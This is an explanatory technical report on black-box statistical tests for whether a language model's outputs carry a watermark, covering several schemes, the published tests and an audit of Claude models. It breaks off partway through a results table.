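# Detecting from API queries alone whether a language model is watermarked

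## What does it mean to detect a watermark without the key?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider puts into the model's choice of words. A secret key determines the pattern, and anyone with the key can check text for it, while an ordinary reader notices nothing. Providers want watermarks so that they, or a school or a platform, can later recognise text their model wrote. Google DeepMind put its scheme, SynthID-Text, into the Gemini app in 2024. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) set out to check an announcement that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of the same scheme.

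Someone who lacks the key and can only send prompts and read replies may still want to know whether a model is watermarked. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), by Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, introduced the first rigorous tests for this, one for each of the three main families of watermark.

### How a model picks a token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token *i* a raw score, its logit *l*ᵢ. The software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and turns them into probabilities:

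p(i) = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

Then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose only two words are in play and their logits differ by 0.2. At *T* = 1 the model picks them 55% and 45% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the gap counts double, and the split becomes 60/40. (At *T* = 1 the gap between two candidates equals log(p/(1−p)), where *p* is the first word's probability. Statisticians call that quantity a logit too.)

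The watermarks discussed here act at the end of this process and don't change the model itself. Some change the probabilities just before the draw, and others replace the random numbers that decide it. Both kinds need more than one plausible next word. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Barack", where the next word is almost always "Obama". Forbidding "Obama" there would produce nonsense, while allowing it would leave hardly any trace of the watermark.

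### Marked text and marked models

Is this text marked? That is the question of keyed detection. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key splits the vocabulary at every step into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software tilts the draw towards green. A detector with the key recomputes each split and counts. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, then ordinary text of *T* tokens (here a length, no longer a temperature) should contain about γT green ones, and the detector computes how far the actual count G lies above that:

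z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

This is a standard hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that whoever wrote the text knew nothing of the red and green lists. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In one example from the paper, a 36-token passage would be expected to have 9 green tokens by chance but had 28, for a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one doesn't prove it, since the test may have been too weak to detect a watermark.

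A presence test checks whether a model watermarks its text. The tester has no key and so cannot count green-list tokens. The evidence has to come from the model's replies to many prompts that the tester chose. The null hypothesis is that the model carries no watermark of the family under test.

Gloaguen and colleagues also gave the tester minimal access. The tester can write prompts and read replies, but cannot set the temperature or sampling method, or see any probabilities. This is the strictest form of black-box access, and roughly what anyone with a chat window has.

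### The sampling rules

The scheme with green and red tokens is the prototype of the **Red-Green** family. Its simplest variant, LeftHash, hashes the last token, multiplies the result by the key and uses the product to seed a pseudorandom generator, which picks a share γ of the vocabulary as green. LeftHash then adds a boost δ to every green token's logit. A boost of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², about 7.4. The tokens that determine the split are called the context, and their number is the context length *h*, which is 1 for LeftHash. SelfHash uses the three previous tokens and the candidate itself. For each candidate, it multiplies the smallest of the four hashes by the candidate's own hash and by the key, and the product determines whether that candidate is green. In both variants, the tokens before the context, called the prefix, don't affect the colours.

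**Fixed-Sampling** watermarks leave the probabilities alone and replace the dice. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, have the provider store a secret sequence of n_key random entries. Each reply starts at a random position in the sequence and uses one entry per token, in order. There are two versions:

- In ITS (inverse transform sampling), an entry consists of a number *u* between 0 and 1 and an ordering of the vocabulary. Lay the tokens end to end in that order, each as long as its probability, and the next token is the one on which *u* lands.
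- In EXP (exponential minimum sampling), an entry holds a separate random number uᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is the one with the smallest −log(uᵢ)/pᵢ.

If the entries are random, both rules pick each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Once the starting position is fixed, though, the rest of the process is deterministic, so the same prompt produces the same reply word for word. The starting position is chosen at random to prevent this repetition. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that several sampling rules need some such fix because they return one fixed output for any given key and prompt.

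The **Cache-Augmented** schemes go back to using a context, commonly the last five tokens, which they hash with the key into a code. In δ-reweight, the code is a number between 0 and 1 that picks the token in the same way as *u* does in ITS. In γ-reweight, the code is an ordering of the vocabulary. The scheme lays the tokens end to end in that order, discards the first half of the line, stretches the second half to full length, and draws a token at random from the result. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiPmark, a gentler version of γ-reweight with a parameter α between 0 and 0.5. DiPmark moves the probability in the first α of the line to the last α. Setting α = 0.5 gives γ-reweight.

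This family is named for its cache of the contexts it has already watermarked. When a context recurs, the software samples normally, because the same context and key would produce the same ordering again, and two choices that should be independent would be biased in the same direction. The DiPmark algorithm starts with an empty cache for each reply. Gloaguen and colleagues pointed out that nobody had worked out how a live service would maintain a cache. They assumed one that covers many replies, either for one user or for all users, and is cleared from time to time.

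### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. In principle, the software draws a large number of candidates from the model's own probabilities, repeats included, and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each token a score of 0 or 1, which depends on the context and the token. The higher score in each pair wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners are then paired off again and scored with a new key, until one token is left. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 keys, one per round, and a default window of five tokens, made up of four context tokens and the one being chosen. Thirty rounds would take more than a billion candidates, so in practice the software calculates the winning probabilities directly. In a single round, if the tokens with score 1 have total probability *S*, a token with probability *p* and score *g* wins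 with probability p(1 + g − S).

The scheme also uses repeated-context masking, which means it keeps a history of contexts and leaves any repeat occurrence unmarked. Desyatirikov notes that in the public reference code, this history starts empty with each reply and doesn't include contexts from the prompt.

For the ETH tests, SynthID-Text counts as a Red-Green scheme even though it works quite differently from adding a constant to green logits. As long as the keys stay the same, it consistently favors some words over others in each context, which is all the tests require.

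### The average over keys

People had good reason to expect that some of these watermarks would be undetectable. *BiMark* (2025) gives the standard definition of an unbiased scheme, in which the watermarked distribution over next tokens, averaged over all keys, equals the model's original distribution. Fixed-Sampling and Cache-Augmented schemes meet this definition, and so does SynthID-Text when its tournament is between pairs. A single reply written under a randomly chosen key is therefore exactly as probable as it would have been with no watermark, so no test on that one reply can do better than guessing. Wu, Hu and colleagues named stealth first among their reasons for wanting unbiased schemes, and Gloaguen and colleagues quote another group's hope that it would be "impossible for users to discern" a watermark.

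The trouble is that the average runs over keys that the provider never used. A real service picks a key and keeps it.

γ-reweight uses the key and the context to order the candidate words along a line from 0 to 1, where each word takes up a length equal to its probability. It then discards the first half of the line and stretches the second half to full length. For example, word A might have a probability of 55% and word B 45%. If A comes first, it fills the line from 0 to 0.55, so the second half contains 0.05 of A and 0.45 of B, and stretching doubles these to a 10/90 split. If B comes first, it fills only the line from 0 to 0.45 and is discarded entirely, which leaves A with 100%. The two orders are equally likely, so A's average probability is still (10 + 100)/2 = 55%, but no key gives a 55/45 split at a marked position.

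The same sum for the other schemes that use a context (at temperature 1, rounded) looks like this:

| Scheme | What 55/45 becomes under one key and context | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Green, δ = 2, γ = ½ | 90/10, 14/86, or no change | 54/46 |
| δ-reweight | 100/0 or 0/100 | 55/45 |
| γ-reweight | 10/90 or 100/0 | 55/45 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 25/75 or 85/15 | 55/45 |
| SynthID-Text, one round only | 80/20, 30/70, or no change | 55/45 |

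Only Red-Green has the wrong average, and the error is small. It doesn't stand out at all in the middle column, the only one a tester can observe.

Suppose a watermark changes the split between words A and B from 55/45 to 10/90. A single reply containing B would not be unusual, since B appears 45% of the time without the watermark. But if a tester sends the same prompt twenty times, to a service that restarts its history with each reply, and gets B eighteen times, the p-value is about 0.00004 under the null hypothesis that B has its natural 45% probability. A history that carried over between replies would hide this bias after the first reply, but the later replies would show the tester the true 55/45 split for comparison.

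Fixed-Sampling schemes have no context for a tester to hold constant, but they can be detected through repeated replies. Kuditipudi and colleagues state that their guarantee for a series of replies holds only while no part of the key sequence is reused. By the birthday paradox, the same starting position is likely to recur after on the order of √n_key replies, where n_key is the length of the key sequence. For a sequence of 2,048 entries, that is about 45 replies. When a starting position recurs, the same prompt produces the same reply.

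Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. They call a watermark weakly distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of one reply, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of replies. Existing schemes are only weakly distortion-free, and the paper proves that when keys recur, a strongly distortion-free watermark has zero strength, so even the provider can't detect it. If the provider used a fresh key for every reply, the detector would have to try them all. If one key gives a false alarm with probability p₀, then M keys give at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^M. At a rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, ten thousand keys would wrongly flag about a quarter of all human writing.

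Measurements also show the effect. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) compared replies to repeated prompts. On most of its scores, replies watermarked with γ-reweight differed more from the original model's replies than an unmarked model's replies did.

### What the tester has to compare with

A real tester wouldn't know that B's natural rate was 45%, as the tester in the example did. Even an unwatermarked model may well choose B nine times out of ten. The earliest work on presence tests did not solve this problem. *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* (Tang, Uberti and Shlomi, 2023) proposed three methods, each of which needed something that an outsider rarely has.

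Two of the methods need the model's logits. The stronger one averages the logits over many prompts with the same ending, so that the green list stays fixed while everything else varies, and then checks whether the distribution of these averages has two peaks. On Alpaca-LoRA, a small open model, it worked only when δ was at least 5, whereas a Red-Green watermark is already easy to detect with the key at δ = 2.

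The remaining method needs only text. The tester asks the model for a random number between 1 and 100 a thousand times and compares the answers with a thousand from an unwatermarked copy of the same model. This method was far more sensitive. On Alpaca-LoRA, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, even δ = 1 gave an average p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. But providers don't release unwatermarked copies. A tester could use an older snapshot of the model instead, but Tang and colleagues concede that the method can't tell a watermark from a routine update, which would also change the numbers.

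Gloaguen and colleagues tested for watermarks without using logits or an unwatermarked copy of the model. They compared a model's replies with one another, looking, for instance, for a preference for certain words that changes when the last few tokens change but not when only earlier text does. This mostly worked on open models, where they could add the watermark themselves and check the answer.

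## How do the three tests work, and how well do they do on open models?

Gloaguen and colleagues built one test for each of three families of watermarks, based on the distinct trace each family leaves when someone sends many similar prompts. Under a Red-Green scheme, the model's word preferences shift when the context changes. Under a Fixed-Sampling scheme, replies start to repeat. Under a Cache-Augmented scheme, the odds of a word depend on whether its context is already in the cache.

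### The Red-Green test

The tester needs the model to make a random choice immediately after a context that the tester controls. The tester therefore asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The prompt includes an example that uses other words, to avoid favouring any of the four. The model copies the sentence and adds a fruit. "I bought" is the prefix, and the run of digits is the context. If the run is at least as long as the watermark's context, changing the digit changes which fruits are green, but changing the verb does not.

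The tester first tries out lists of fruits until the model stops giving the same answer every time, and notes the most common pick, say plums. The main run then combines ten prefixes with nine digits and collects 100 valid replies for each of the 90 pairs, or 9,000 in all. For each pair the tester works out the share *p* of replies that chose plums and converts it to a logit, log(p/(1−p)). The result is a grid with ten rows for the prefixes and nine columns for the digits. Gloaguen and colleagues model each entry as a sum:

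logit = (the model's own liking for plums) + (a shift that depends only on the digit) + noise

Without a watermark, the shift is zero everywhere.

Suppose the model picks plums half of the time at temperature 1, which is a logit of 0, and the watermark has δ = 2. In the column for the digit 7, plums is green and the other three fruits are red, so the boost raises its share to 88% and its logit to 2. The verb doesn't affect the colours, so this happens in all ten rows. If plums were red and the other three green, its share would drop to 12%. If all four fruits had the same colour, nothing would change.

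The tester then looks for columns like this one:

1. Subtract each row's median from the row. This removes any liking for plums that goes with a particular verb.
2. Estimate the noise, σ̂, as the square root of the median row variance.
3. Flag every cell below −1.96σ̂ as red and every cell above 1.96σ̂ as green.
4. In each column, count the red flags and the green flags and keep the larger count. The statistic *S* is the largest of these nine counts minus the smallest.

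If only the 7 column moves, σ̂ is about 0.7, mostly because of the watermarked column itself, and the threshold is about 1.4. The logit of 2 exceeds the threshold in nearly every row, so *S* is 9 or 10 out of a maximum of 10. In an unmarked model, about one cell in twenty is flagged by chance. Those flags are scattered across the grid, so *S* is usually 1 or 2. The released code estimates the noise differently, which matters for the later audit of Claude.

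To get a p-value, the tester randomly shuffles the 90 logits 10,000 times, recomputing *S* each time. The p-value is the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the share of shuffles with an *S* at least as large as the original *S*. Shuffling scatters the ten high values, and only about one shuffle in 640 billion would put all ten back into a single column.

This comparison is fair only if an unmarked model's choice of fruit doesn't depend on the digit. It also treats the measured shares as if they were the true probabilities. Gloaguen and colleagues checked the effect of that simplification on Llama2-13B by resampling the replies, and found that the p-values settled into a narrow range with 100 or more replies per pair. They left the resampling out of their main results to save computing time.

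### The Fixed-Sampling test

To detect a Fixed-Sampling watermark, the tester sends one open-ended prompt, "This is the story of", and collects 1,000 replies of 50 tokens each. If the model is unwatermarked, the replies should all be different. A model with this watermark can give only one reply per starting position in its secret sequence, so it can't give more distinct replies than the sequence has entries.

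The chance that a given position never comes up in *n* replies is (1 − 1/n_key)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct replies is therefore:

R(n) = n_key · (1 − (1 − 1/n_key)ⁿ)

If the sequence has 256 entries, 1,000 replies should contain about 251 distinct ones, rising to about 791 for 2,048 entries. Even a sequence about twice as long as the number of queries is detectable, because around 200 of the replies are exact copies of earlier ones.

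The tester uses the Mann-Whitney test to compare the running count of distinct replies with the count for a model that never repeats itself (1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000). The test pools the two lists of numbers, ranks them, and measures whether one list tends to rank lower. It assumes independent observations, but each entry in a running count depends on the one before it. The very small p-values therefore shouldn't be taken literally, though the gap between the counts is large enough to be convincing without them.

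The test works only if an unmarked model doesn't repeat itself, and at a low temperature it might. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this on three Llama models at temperatures from 0.4 to 0.8. The number of repeats fell exponentially as the replies got longer, and replies of a little over 200 tokens would have been enough to eliminate them even at 0.4. A tester who sees repeats at 50 tokens can therefore ask for longer replies before concluding anything.

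### The Cache-Augmented test

A Cache-Augmented scheme samples normally once a context is in its cache, so the tester can get the model's odds without the watermark from the watermarked service itself. The test prompt tells the model to write a long random string and then choose between two fruits. Nobody else is likely to use that string, so the tester knows whether the cache contains it.

The tester sends the prompt once to put the string into the cache and discards the reply. The tester then estimates the natural odds from the next 75 replies. To estimate the watermarked odds, the tester collects another 75 replies, making sure the cache is empty before each one. If all users share one cache, the tester waits for the provider to clear it. If each user has a separate cache, the tester can flood it with other queries or switch accounts.

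Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets of 75 if the odds were the same in both. In the earlier example, where γ-reweight turns 55/45 into 10/90, the tester would see the first fruit about 41 times with the context cached and about 8 times without, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. DiPmark with α = 0.3 changes the odds less, so the test is less likely to detect it.

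If the provider doesn't use a cache, these schemes behave like Red-Green ones. Gloaguen and colleagues ran the Red-Green test on cache-free versions of DiPmark, γ-reweight and δ-reweight, and it detected all of them on all three models they tried.

### Results on seven open models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran all three tests on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each model without a watermark and with each kind of watermark, to check whether a test missed a watermark or reported the wrong one. They repeated each experiment 100 times, using five keys for the Red-Green schemes, and reported the median p-value.

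The tests did very well, judged by their median p-values. Of the 91 combinations of model and watermark, 89 had a median below 0.05 on the matching test. When a test was run on an unmarked model, or on one with a watermark from another family, the median was never below 0.12. At GPT-4o's November 2024 prices, the Red-Green test would cost about $2.43, the Fixed-Sampling test $0.28 and the Cache-Augmented test $0.10. The Red-Green figure assumes nine prefixes, and with the ten actually used it would be about $2.70.

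But a median below 0.05 only means that the test succeeds at least half of the time. The appendix also gives detection rates, meaning the share of runs with a p-value below 0.05, and these are less even:

| Model | Red-Green (range over eight settings) | Fixed-Sampling (both key lengths) | DiPmark, α = 0.3 | γ-reweight (DiPmark, α = 0.5) | δ-reweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
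| Llama2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama2-13B | 54–100% | 100% | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| Llama2-70B | 64–100% | 100% | 78% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 82–100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Yi1.5-9B | contradictory (see below) | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0–100% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The Fixed-Sampling test detected the watermark in every run. The Red-Green test did worst on Qwen2-7B, where it failed in every run for two of the eight settings: LeftHash with δ = 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, and SelfHash with δ = 4 and half of it green. The 54% on Llama2-13B was for LeftHash with δ = 2 and half of the vocabulary green, an ordinary choice of settings. A larger boost did not always help. On Llama2-70B, with half of the vocabulary green, the test detected LeftHash every time at δ = 2 but only 64% of the time at δ = 4.

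Detection rates for DiPmark on Llama2-13B were only 56% and 62%. In simulations where the two fruits were equally likely, the Cache-Augmented test caught every watermark with at most 100 replies per phase. The real models often failed to follow the instruction when they had to copy the random string, which may explain part of the gap.

The figures for Yi1.5-9B can't all be right. In the table for the 5% level, the Red-Green test misses three of the eight settings in every run, but in the table for the 1% level it detects all eight every time. Any p-value below 0.01 is also below 0.05, so a setting detected at the 1% level must also be detected at the 5% level. The median p-values for all eight settings are 0.000, which fits the 1% table. Yi1.5-9B's row in the 5% table is also identical to Qwen2-7B's row in the 1% table, so it looks like a copying error. If so, the test worked on Yi1.5-9B,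 and Qwen2-7B is the only model on which a setting went entirely undetected.

### False alarms

A test at the 5% significance level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. The Cache-Augmented test exceeded this rate in several settings, reaching 14% on Llama2-70B with a SelfHash watermark. Its average over all settings without a Cache-Augmented watermark was 3.7%, though, so the high rates may be mostly chance. The Fixed-Sampling test gave a false alarm in 30% of runs on Yi1.5-9B with DiPmark, but almost never did elsewhere.

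A tester who doesn't know which watermark to expect will run all three tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Gloaguen and colleagues note that their rates don't correct for this. The effect was small in their experiments. The Red-Green and Fixed-Sampling tests hardly ever gave a false alarm on an unmarked model, and the average false-alarm rates of the three tests add up to only about 5%.

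A cautious tester can use a stricter threshold, such as 1.7% for each test, but will miss more watermarks. At the 1% level, the detection rate for DiPmark on Llama2-13B falls to 12% for both values of α, and the rate for the LeftHash setting that had 54% falls to 10%. Accusing a provider of secretly watermarking would require at least that level of care. The tests are much better at confirming a strong watermark than at ruling out a weak one, and Gloaguen and colleagues say the tests have no theoretical guarantee of power.

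### SynthID-Text on open models

Google DeepMind released SynthID-Text after the first version of the ETH paper, so Gloaguen and colleagues hadn't designed their tests for it. They added it to Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, and ran the Red-Green test 100 times. The median p-value was 0.000.

The Red-Green test needs one change to work on SynthID-Text. The run of digits must be exactly as long as the watermark's context, whereas for other Red-Green schemes it can be longer, because SynthID-Text uses repeated-context masking, which turns the watermark off when a context has already appeared. Suppose the context is four tokens long and each digit is one token. After "3333", the context is new, so the scheme watermarks the choice of fruit. After "33333", the context 3333 has already appeared before the last digit, so the model picks the fruit without a watermark. A tester who doesn't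 know the context length has to find it first or try several.

Desyatirikov reproduced both results in 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, with a context of four tokens and ten simulated replies per cell. *S* was 10, its maximum, with four digits and 0 with five. On the unmarked model it was 1. At this watermark's default strength, the test needed far fewer replies than the ETH team had used. With a single reply in each of the 90 cells, it still detected the watermark in 28 of 30 trials. Shrinking the grid reduced detection more. With three prefixes and three digits, detection fell to about two thirds even when Desyatirikov used the exact probabilities, because a grid that small has too few possible arrangements for a shuffle to show that a result is unusual.

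### One method for every family

In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024), Liu, Guan and colleagues aim to detect all these watermarks with a single method, Water-Probe, which also relies on text alone. They start from two questions with similar answers, such as one that asks for a populous country and one that asks for a country with a lot of land. The model has to write a few irrelevant words, such as "D seven tiger", before it answers. If the watermark uses the preceding tokens as context, those words determine which countries it favours.

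The tester compares the answers after "D seven tiger" with the answers after "K four cat". On an unmarked model, any difference is sampling noise, and the noise for one question has nothing to do with the noise for the other. On a watermarked model, a switch of opening words that favours India over China for population should do the same for area. Liu and colleagues rank the countries by how often the model names them, take the difference in ranks between two openings, and measure how similar that difference is for the two questions. Averaged over all pairs of openings, the similarity S̄ should be near 0 without a watermark and clearly positive with one. Their test statistic is:

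z = (S̄ − 0.1) / σ

The 0.1 allows for some influence of the opening words on the answer, and σ is the standard deviation over three repeats of the experiment. A *z* between 4 and 10 counts as moderate confidence, and anything higher counts as high confidence.

There are two versions. In the first, the tester dictates the opening words, using 50 different openings. This works for schemes with a context but not for Fixed-Sampling, where the opening words don't determine the key. In the second, the model makes up an opening from a random letter, a number and an animal, and the tester groups the replies by opening. Under a Fixed-Sampling watermark, replies with the same "random" opening mostly come from the same place in the secret sequence, so grouping them roughly holds the key constant.

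Liu and colleagues tried eight watermarking schemes on nine open models. The first version detected the six schemes that use a context but missed the two Fixed-Sampling schemes. Its average similarity score was 0.42 for a standard Red-Green watermark and 0.03 for unmarked models. The second version detected all eight schemes, and no unmarked model scored above 0.09 with either version. The first version gave stable results from about 1,000 replies, but the second needed at least 10,000 because there are 1,040 possible openings and each needs several replies.

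The single method has some advantages over the ETH tests. The tester doesn't have to guess the family, and the second version also detects a variant of Fixed-Sampling watermarks that Liu and colleagues say the ETH approach does not support. But its statistics are weaker. The ETH Red-Green test gets its p-value by shuffling the target model's own data, while Water-Probe relies on a fixed allowance of 0.1 and a standard deviation from only three repeats. With so few repeats, a *z* of 10 corresponds to a p-value of perhaps a few in a thousand, not the 10⁻²³ expected under a normal distribution. A cache that lasted from one reply to the next would also interfere with Water-Probe, because every opening would go unmarked after its first use. The ETH cache test uses this behaviour to detect the watermark.

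Neither approach works on a scheme such as Unigram, which uses the same green list for every context. Changing the digits or the opening words doesn't change the list, and the watermark's constant preference for certain words looks like the model's ordinary bias. For this case, Liu and colleagues compare the model's output with the average output of eight open models. This detected the watermarked models, but it brings back the problem of finding a fair reference. An unwatermarked Llama2-13B got a *z* of 4.5, enough to count as watermarked with moderate confidence.

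## What have the tests shown on commercial models?

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through the companies' APIs and detected no watermarks. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, for the Cache-Augmented test on Claude 3. They later ran the Red-Green test on the Gemini 1.5 Flash API and found no sign of SynthID-Text. This was consistent with Google's statement that it watermarked only text from the Gemini website and app. They didn't test the website because they would have had to collect the replies by hand.

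No company had said that any of these APIs was watermarked, so the results couldn't show whether the tests work on a commercial service. A test that never detects anything would have given the same results. Some of the negative results also depended on assumptions about the service. For the Cache-Augmented test, the ETH team assumed that all users shared one cache, which cleared after 1,000 seconds. If each user had a separate cache, waiting 1,000 seconds might not have cleared it.

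### Anthropic's disclosure

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark that testers could look for. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, in which the key and "a few words that come before" determine the choice between suitable next words. Anthropic did not disclose how long this context is, how many keys it uses, or how it handles repeated contexts.

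Anyone can test the public SynthID-Text code on an open model. But Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that evidence about a family of watermarks is not evidence about one company's version. They found that Anthropic's assurance that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens held up, but it was the only one of the company's assurances they found that outsiders could check on Claude itself.

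Anthropic's keyed detector is in private preview, and Desyatirikov did not have access to it. The audit therefore relied on prompts and replies, and on Anthropic's statements about which models were marked. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was marked, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 were not, so the two older models could serve as controls. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table.

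### Ten attempts on Fable

Desyatirikov began with ten versions of the Red-Green test on Fable, and none of them detected a watermark. The versions covered several ways in which one might have escaped:

- The number had 6, 12 or 24 digits, in case the context was longer than expected.
- A series of numbers of growing length, such as "3 33 333", replaced the single number, in case the watermark's context consisted of whole words instead of tokens.
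- Nonsense words replaced the number, in case the watermark ignored digits.
- Most requests went through Anthropic's batch service and some went individually, in case Anthropic marked only one kind.
- Fable had to write a 150-word paragraph first, in case short replies went unmarked.

One of the ten versions was uninformative because Fable chose pears in 612 of 628 replies. In the other nine versions, the statistic *S* never exceeded 2 out of a possible 10. The same test had given 9 or 10 on a watermarked open model with a similar number of replies.

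On open models, the run of digits had to be exactly as long as SynthID-Text's context, because a longer run made the context repeat. This restriction probably doesn't apply to Claude. Anthropic's token counter suggests that Claude puts three digits in each token and gives the space before the fruit its own token. A context that ends in that space is new no matter how long the number is, so with 24 digits the tester controls a context of up to ten tokens. The test could not detect a watermark with a one-token context, however, because that context would contain only the space.

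The samples were small, with 5 to 13 replies for each combination of verb and number, but that alone doesn't explain the null results. On Qwen2.5-3B with nine keys, ten replies per combination were enough to detect the watermark in 93% of trials, even when the model's choice of fruit was much more predictable than Fable's.

The test could have missed a very weak watermark. With one key instead of the recommended 20 to 30, it detected SynthID-Text in only 7% of trials at 100 replies per combination. At 1,000 replies per combination, or 90,000 in all, the rate was still 13%. More replies barely help because the threshold for flagging a result depends on how much the model's preferences vary from verb to verb, and that variation remains even when the tester knows the probabilities exactly. With two keys, the test always detected the watermark from ten replies per combination. A one-key watermark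 would be unusual, but Anthropic hasn't said how many keys it uses.

### When the prompt counts as history

Desyatirikov found that a small implementation choice might also explain the null results. In the public code, the history used for repeated-context masking leaves out the prompt, so a context that the model copies from the prompt counts as new. Desyatirikov added the prompt to the history and reran the Red-Green test on Qwen2.5-3B.

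*S* fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model. The watermark was still active in the rest of the text, but the ETH prompt spells out the number the model has to copy. The context just before the fruit was therefore a repeat, so the software left the fruit unmarked. Collecting more replies won't help, because there is no bias to measure at that position.

A provider might well want this behaviour, since it keeps the software from marking a user's own text when the model copies it. The experiment shows that the published test would miss the watermark if Claude worked this way, but it doesn't establish that Claude does.

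### Two redesigns that failed

To avoid this problem, a tester needs a context that appears for the first time in the reply. Desyatirikov first tried describing the number instead of spelling it out, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3. On the open model, this detected the watermark whether or not the history included the prompt, with *S* = 8 in both cases. But the test also gave *S* = 6 (p = 0.0007) on the unmarked model, because naming a digit in the instruction had made the model favour certain fruits. The average choice varied twelve times as much from digit to digit as it had with the original wording.

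In the next design, the model had to write two lines in one reply, each with a number and a fruit. Some requests made the second number the same as the first, and others made it different. If the numbers matched, the second fruit had a repeated context and would be unmarked, so a watermark should make the choice of second fruit depend on whether the numbers matched. On Qwen2.5-3B, this design detected both versions of the watermark and gave no false alarms.

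On Claude, the test gave a p-value of 0.001 for both Fable and Haiku 4.5, although Haiku 4.5 was unmarked at the time. Neither model ever chose the same fruit twice, and their choice of first fruit depended on the request. Fable started with bananas in 42% of replies when the numbers had to match and in 13% when they had to differ. Because the models avoided repeating themselves, this changed the second fruit too. This source of false positives had not appeared in tests on the open model and could be found only by testing an unmarked Claude model.

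### The forty-digit test

In Desyatirikov's final design, the prompt contains a forty-digit number with a space after every digit. The model has to write the number without spaces and then choose plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit. The number without spaces first appears when the model writes it, and the instruction draws no attention to any particular digit.

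Fable's choice of fruit depended strongly on the verb, so Desyatirikov also changed the shuffling, mixing results only within each verb's row. This tests whether the last digit shifts the choice in the same direction for different verbs.

Before collecting the data, Desyatirikov wrote down the criteria for a detection. The p-value had to be below 0.01 for Fable and above 0.05 for Haiku 4.5, both models had to vary their choices, and refusals could not cluster on particular digits. Fable gave *S* = 4 and a p-value of 0.0005. Haiku 4.5 gave *S* = 1 and a p-value of 1.00, as did Sonnet 5, which was added later as another control.

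Fable chose kiwis in about 70% of replies when the number ended in 1 or 2, but in only 19% to 24% when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. To compare models, Desyatirikov took each model's most common fruit and measured the gap between its highest and lowest shares across digits, adjusted for differences between verbs. The gap was 0.57 on Fable, 0.07 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 on Sonnet 5. The controls were imperfect because Haiku 4.5 miscopied the number in 55% of its replies and Sonnet 5 in 20%, but neither gave a p-value below 0.05 when Desyatirikov counted only exact copies.

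Desyatirikov still followed the plan and called the result "inconclusive". Fable's safety filter had refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. The plan ruled out claiming a detection under these conditions. A filter that removed more kiwi replies for some digits than for others could have produced the pattern without any watermark, but there was no sign of this. Refusal rates were uncorrelated with the share of kiwis, and the shift was still 0.55 among combinations with few refusals.

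The p-value also depended on how the test estimated the noise. The ETH paper's formula measures variation between digits for the same verb, so a watermark raises the estimate. The released code measures variation between verbs for the same digit, so a watermark that shifts all the verbs together hardly changes the estimate. Shuffling within rows breaks up that common shift and raises the code's estimate, so the shuffled grids have fewer flags and the real grid looks more unusual by comparison.

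*S* was 4 with either noise estimate, but the p-value was 0.0005 with the code's estimate and 0.055 with the paper's. Desyatirikov had chosen the code's estimate in advance, so he didn't pick it for its lower p-value. Still, the result is fragile, because changing the noise estimate moves the p-value across the usual 5% threshold. The shift of 0.57 doesn't use either estimate, and is better evidence that Fable's choices depended on the last digit.

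### The same test in November

On 8 November 2026, Desyatirikov repeated the forty-digit test on Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, having interpreted Anthropic's support table as listing text watermarks for both. Desyatirikov also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had watermarked since their release. The last column of the results table compares each model with Fable by how the share of kiwis varied with the last digit.

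| Model | Month | Text watermark | *S* | p-value | Shift | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | yes | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | no | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | yes | 4 | 0.016 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
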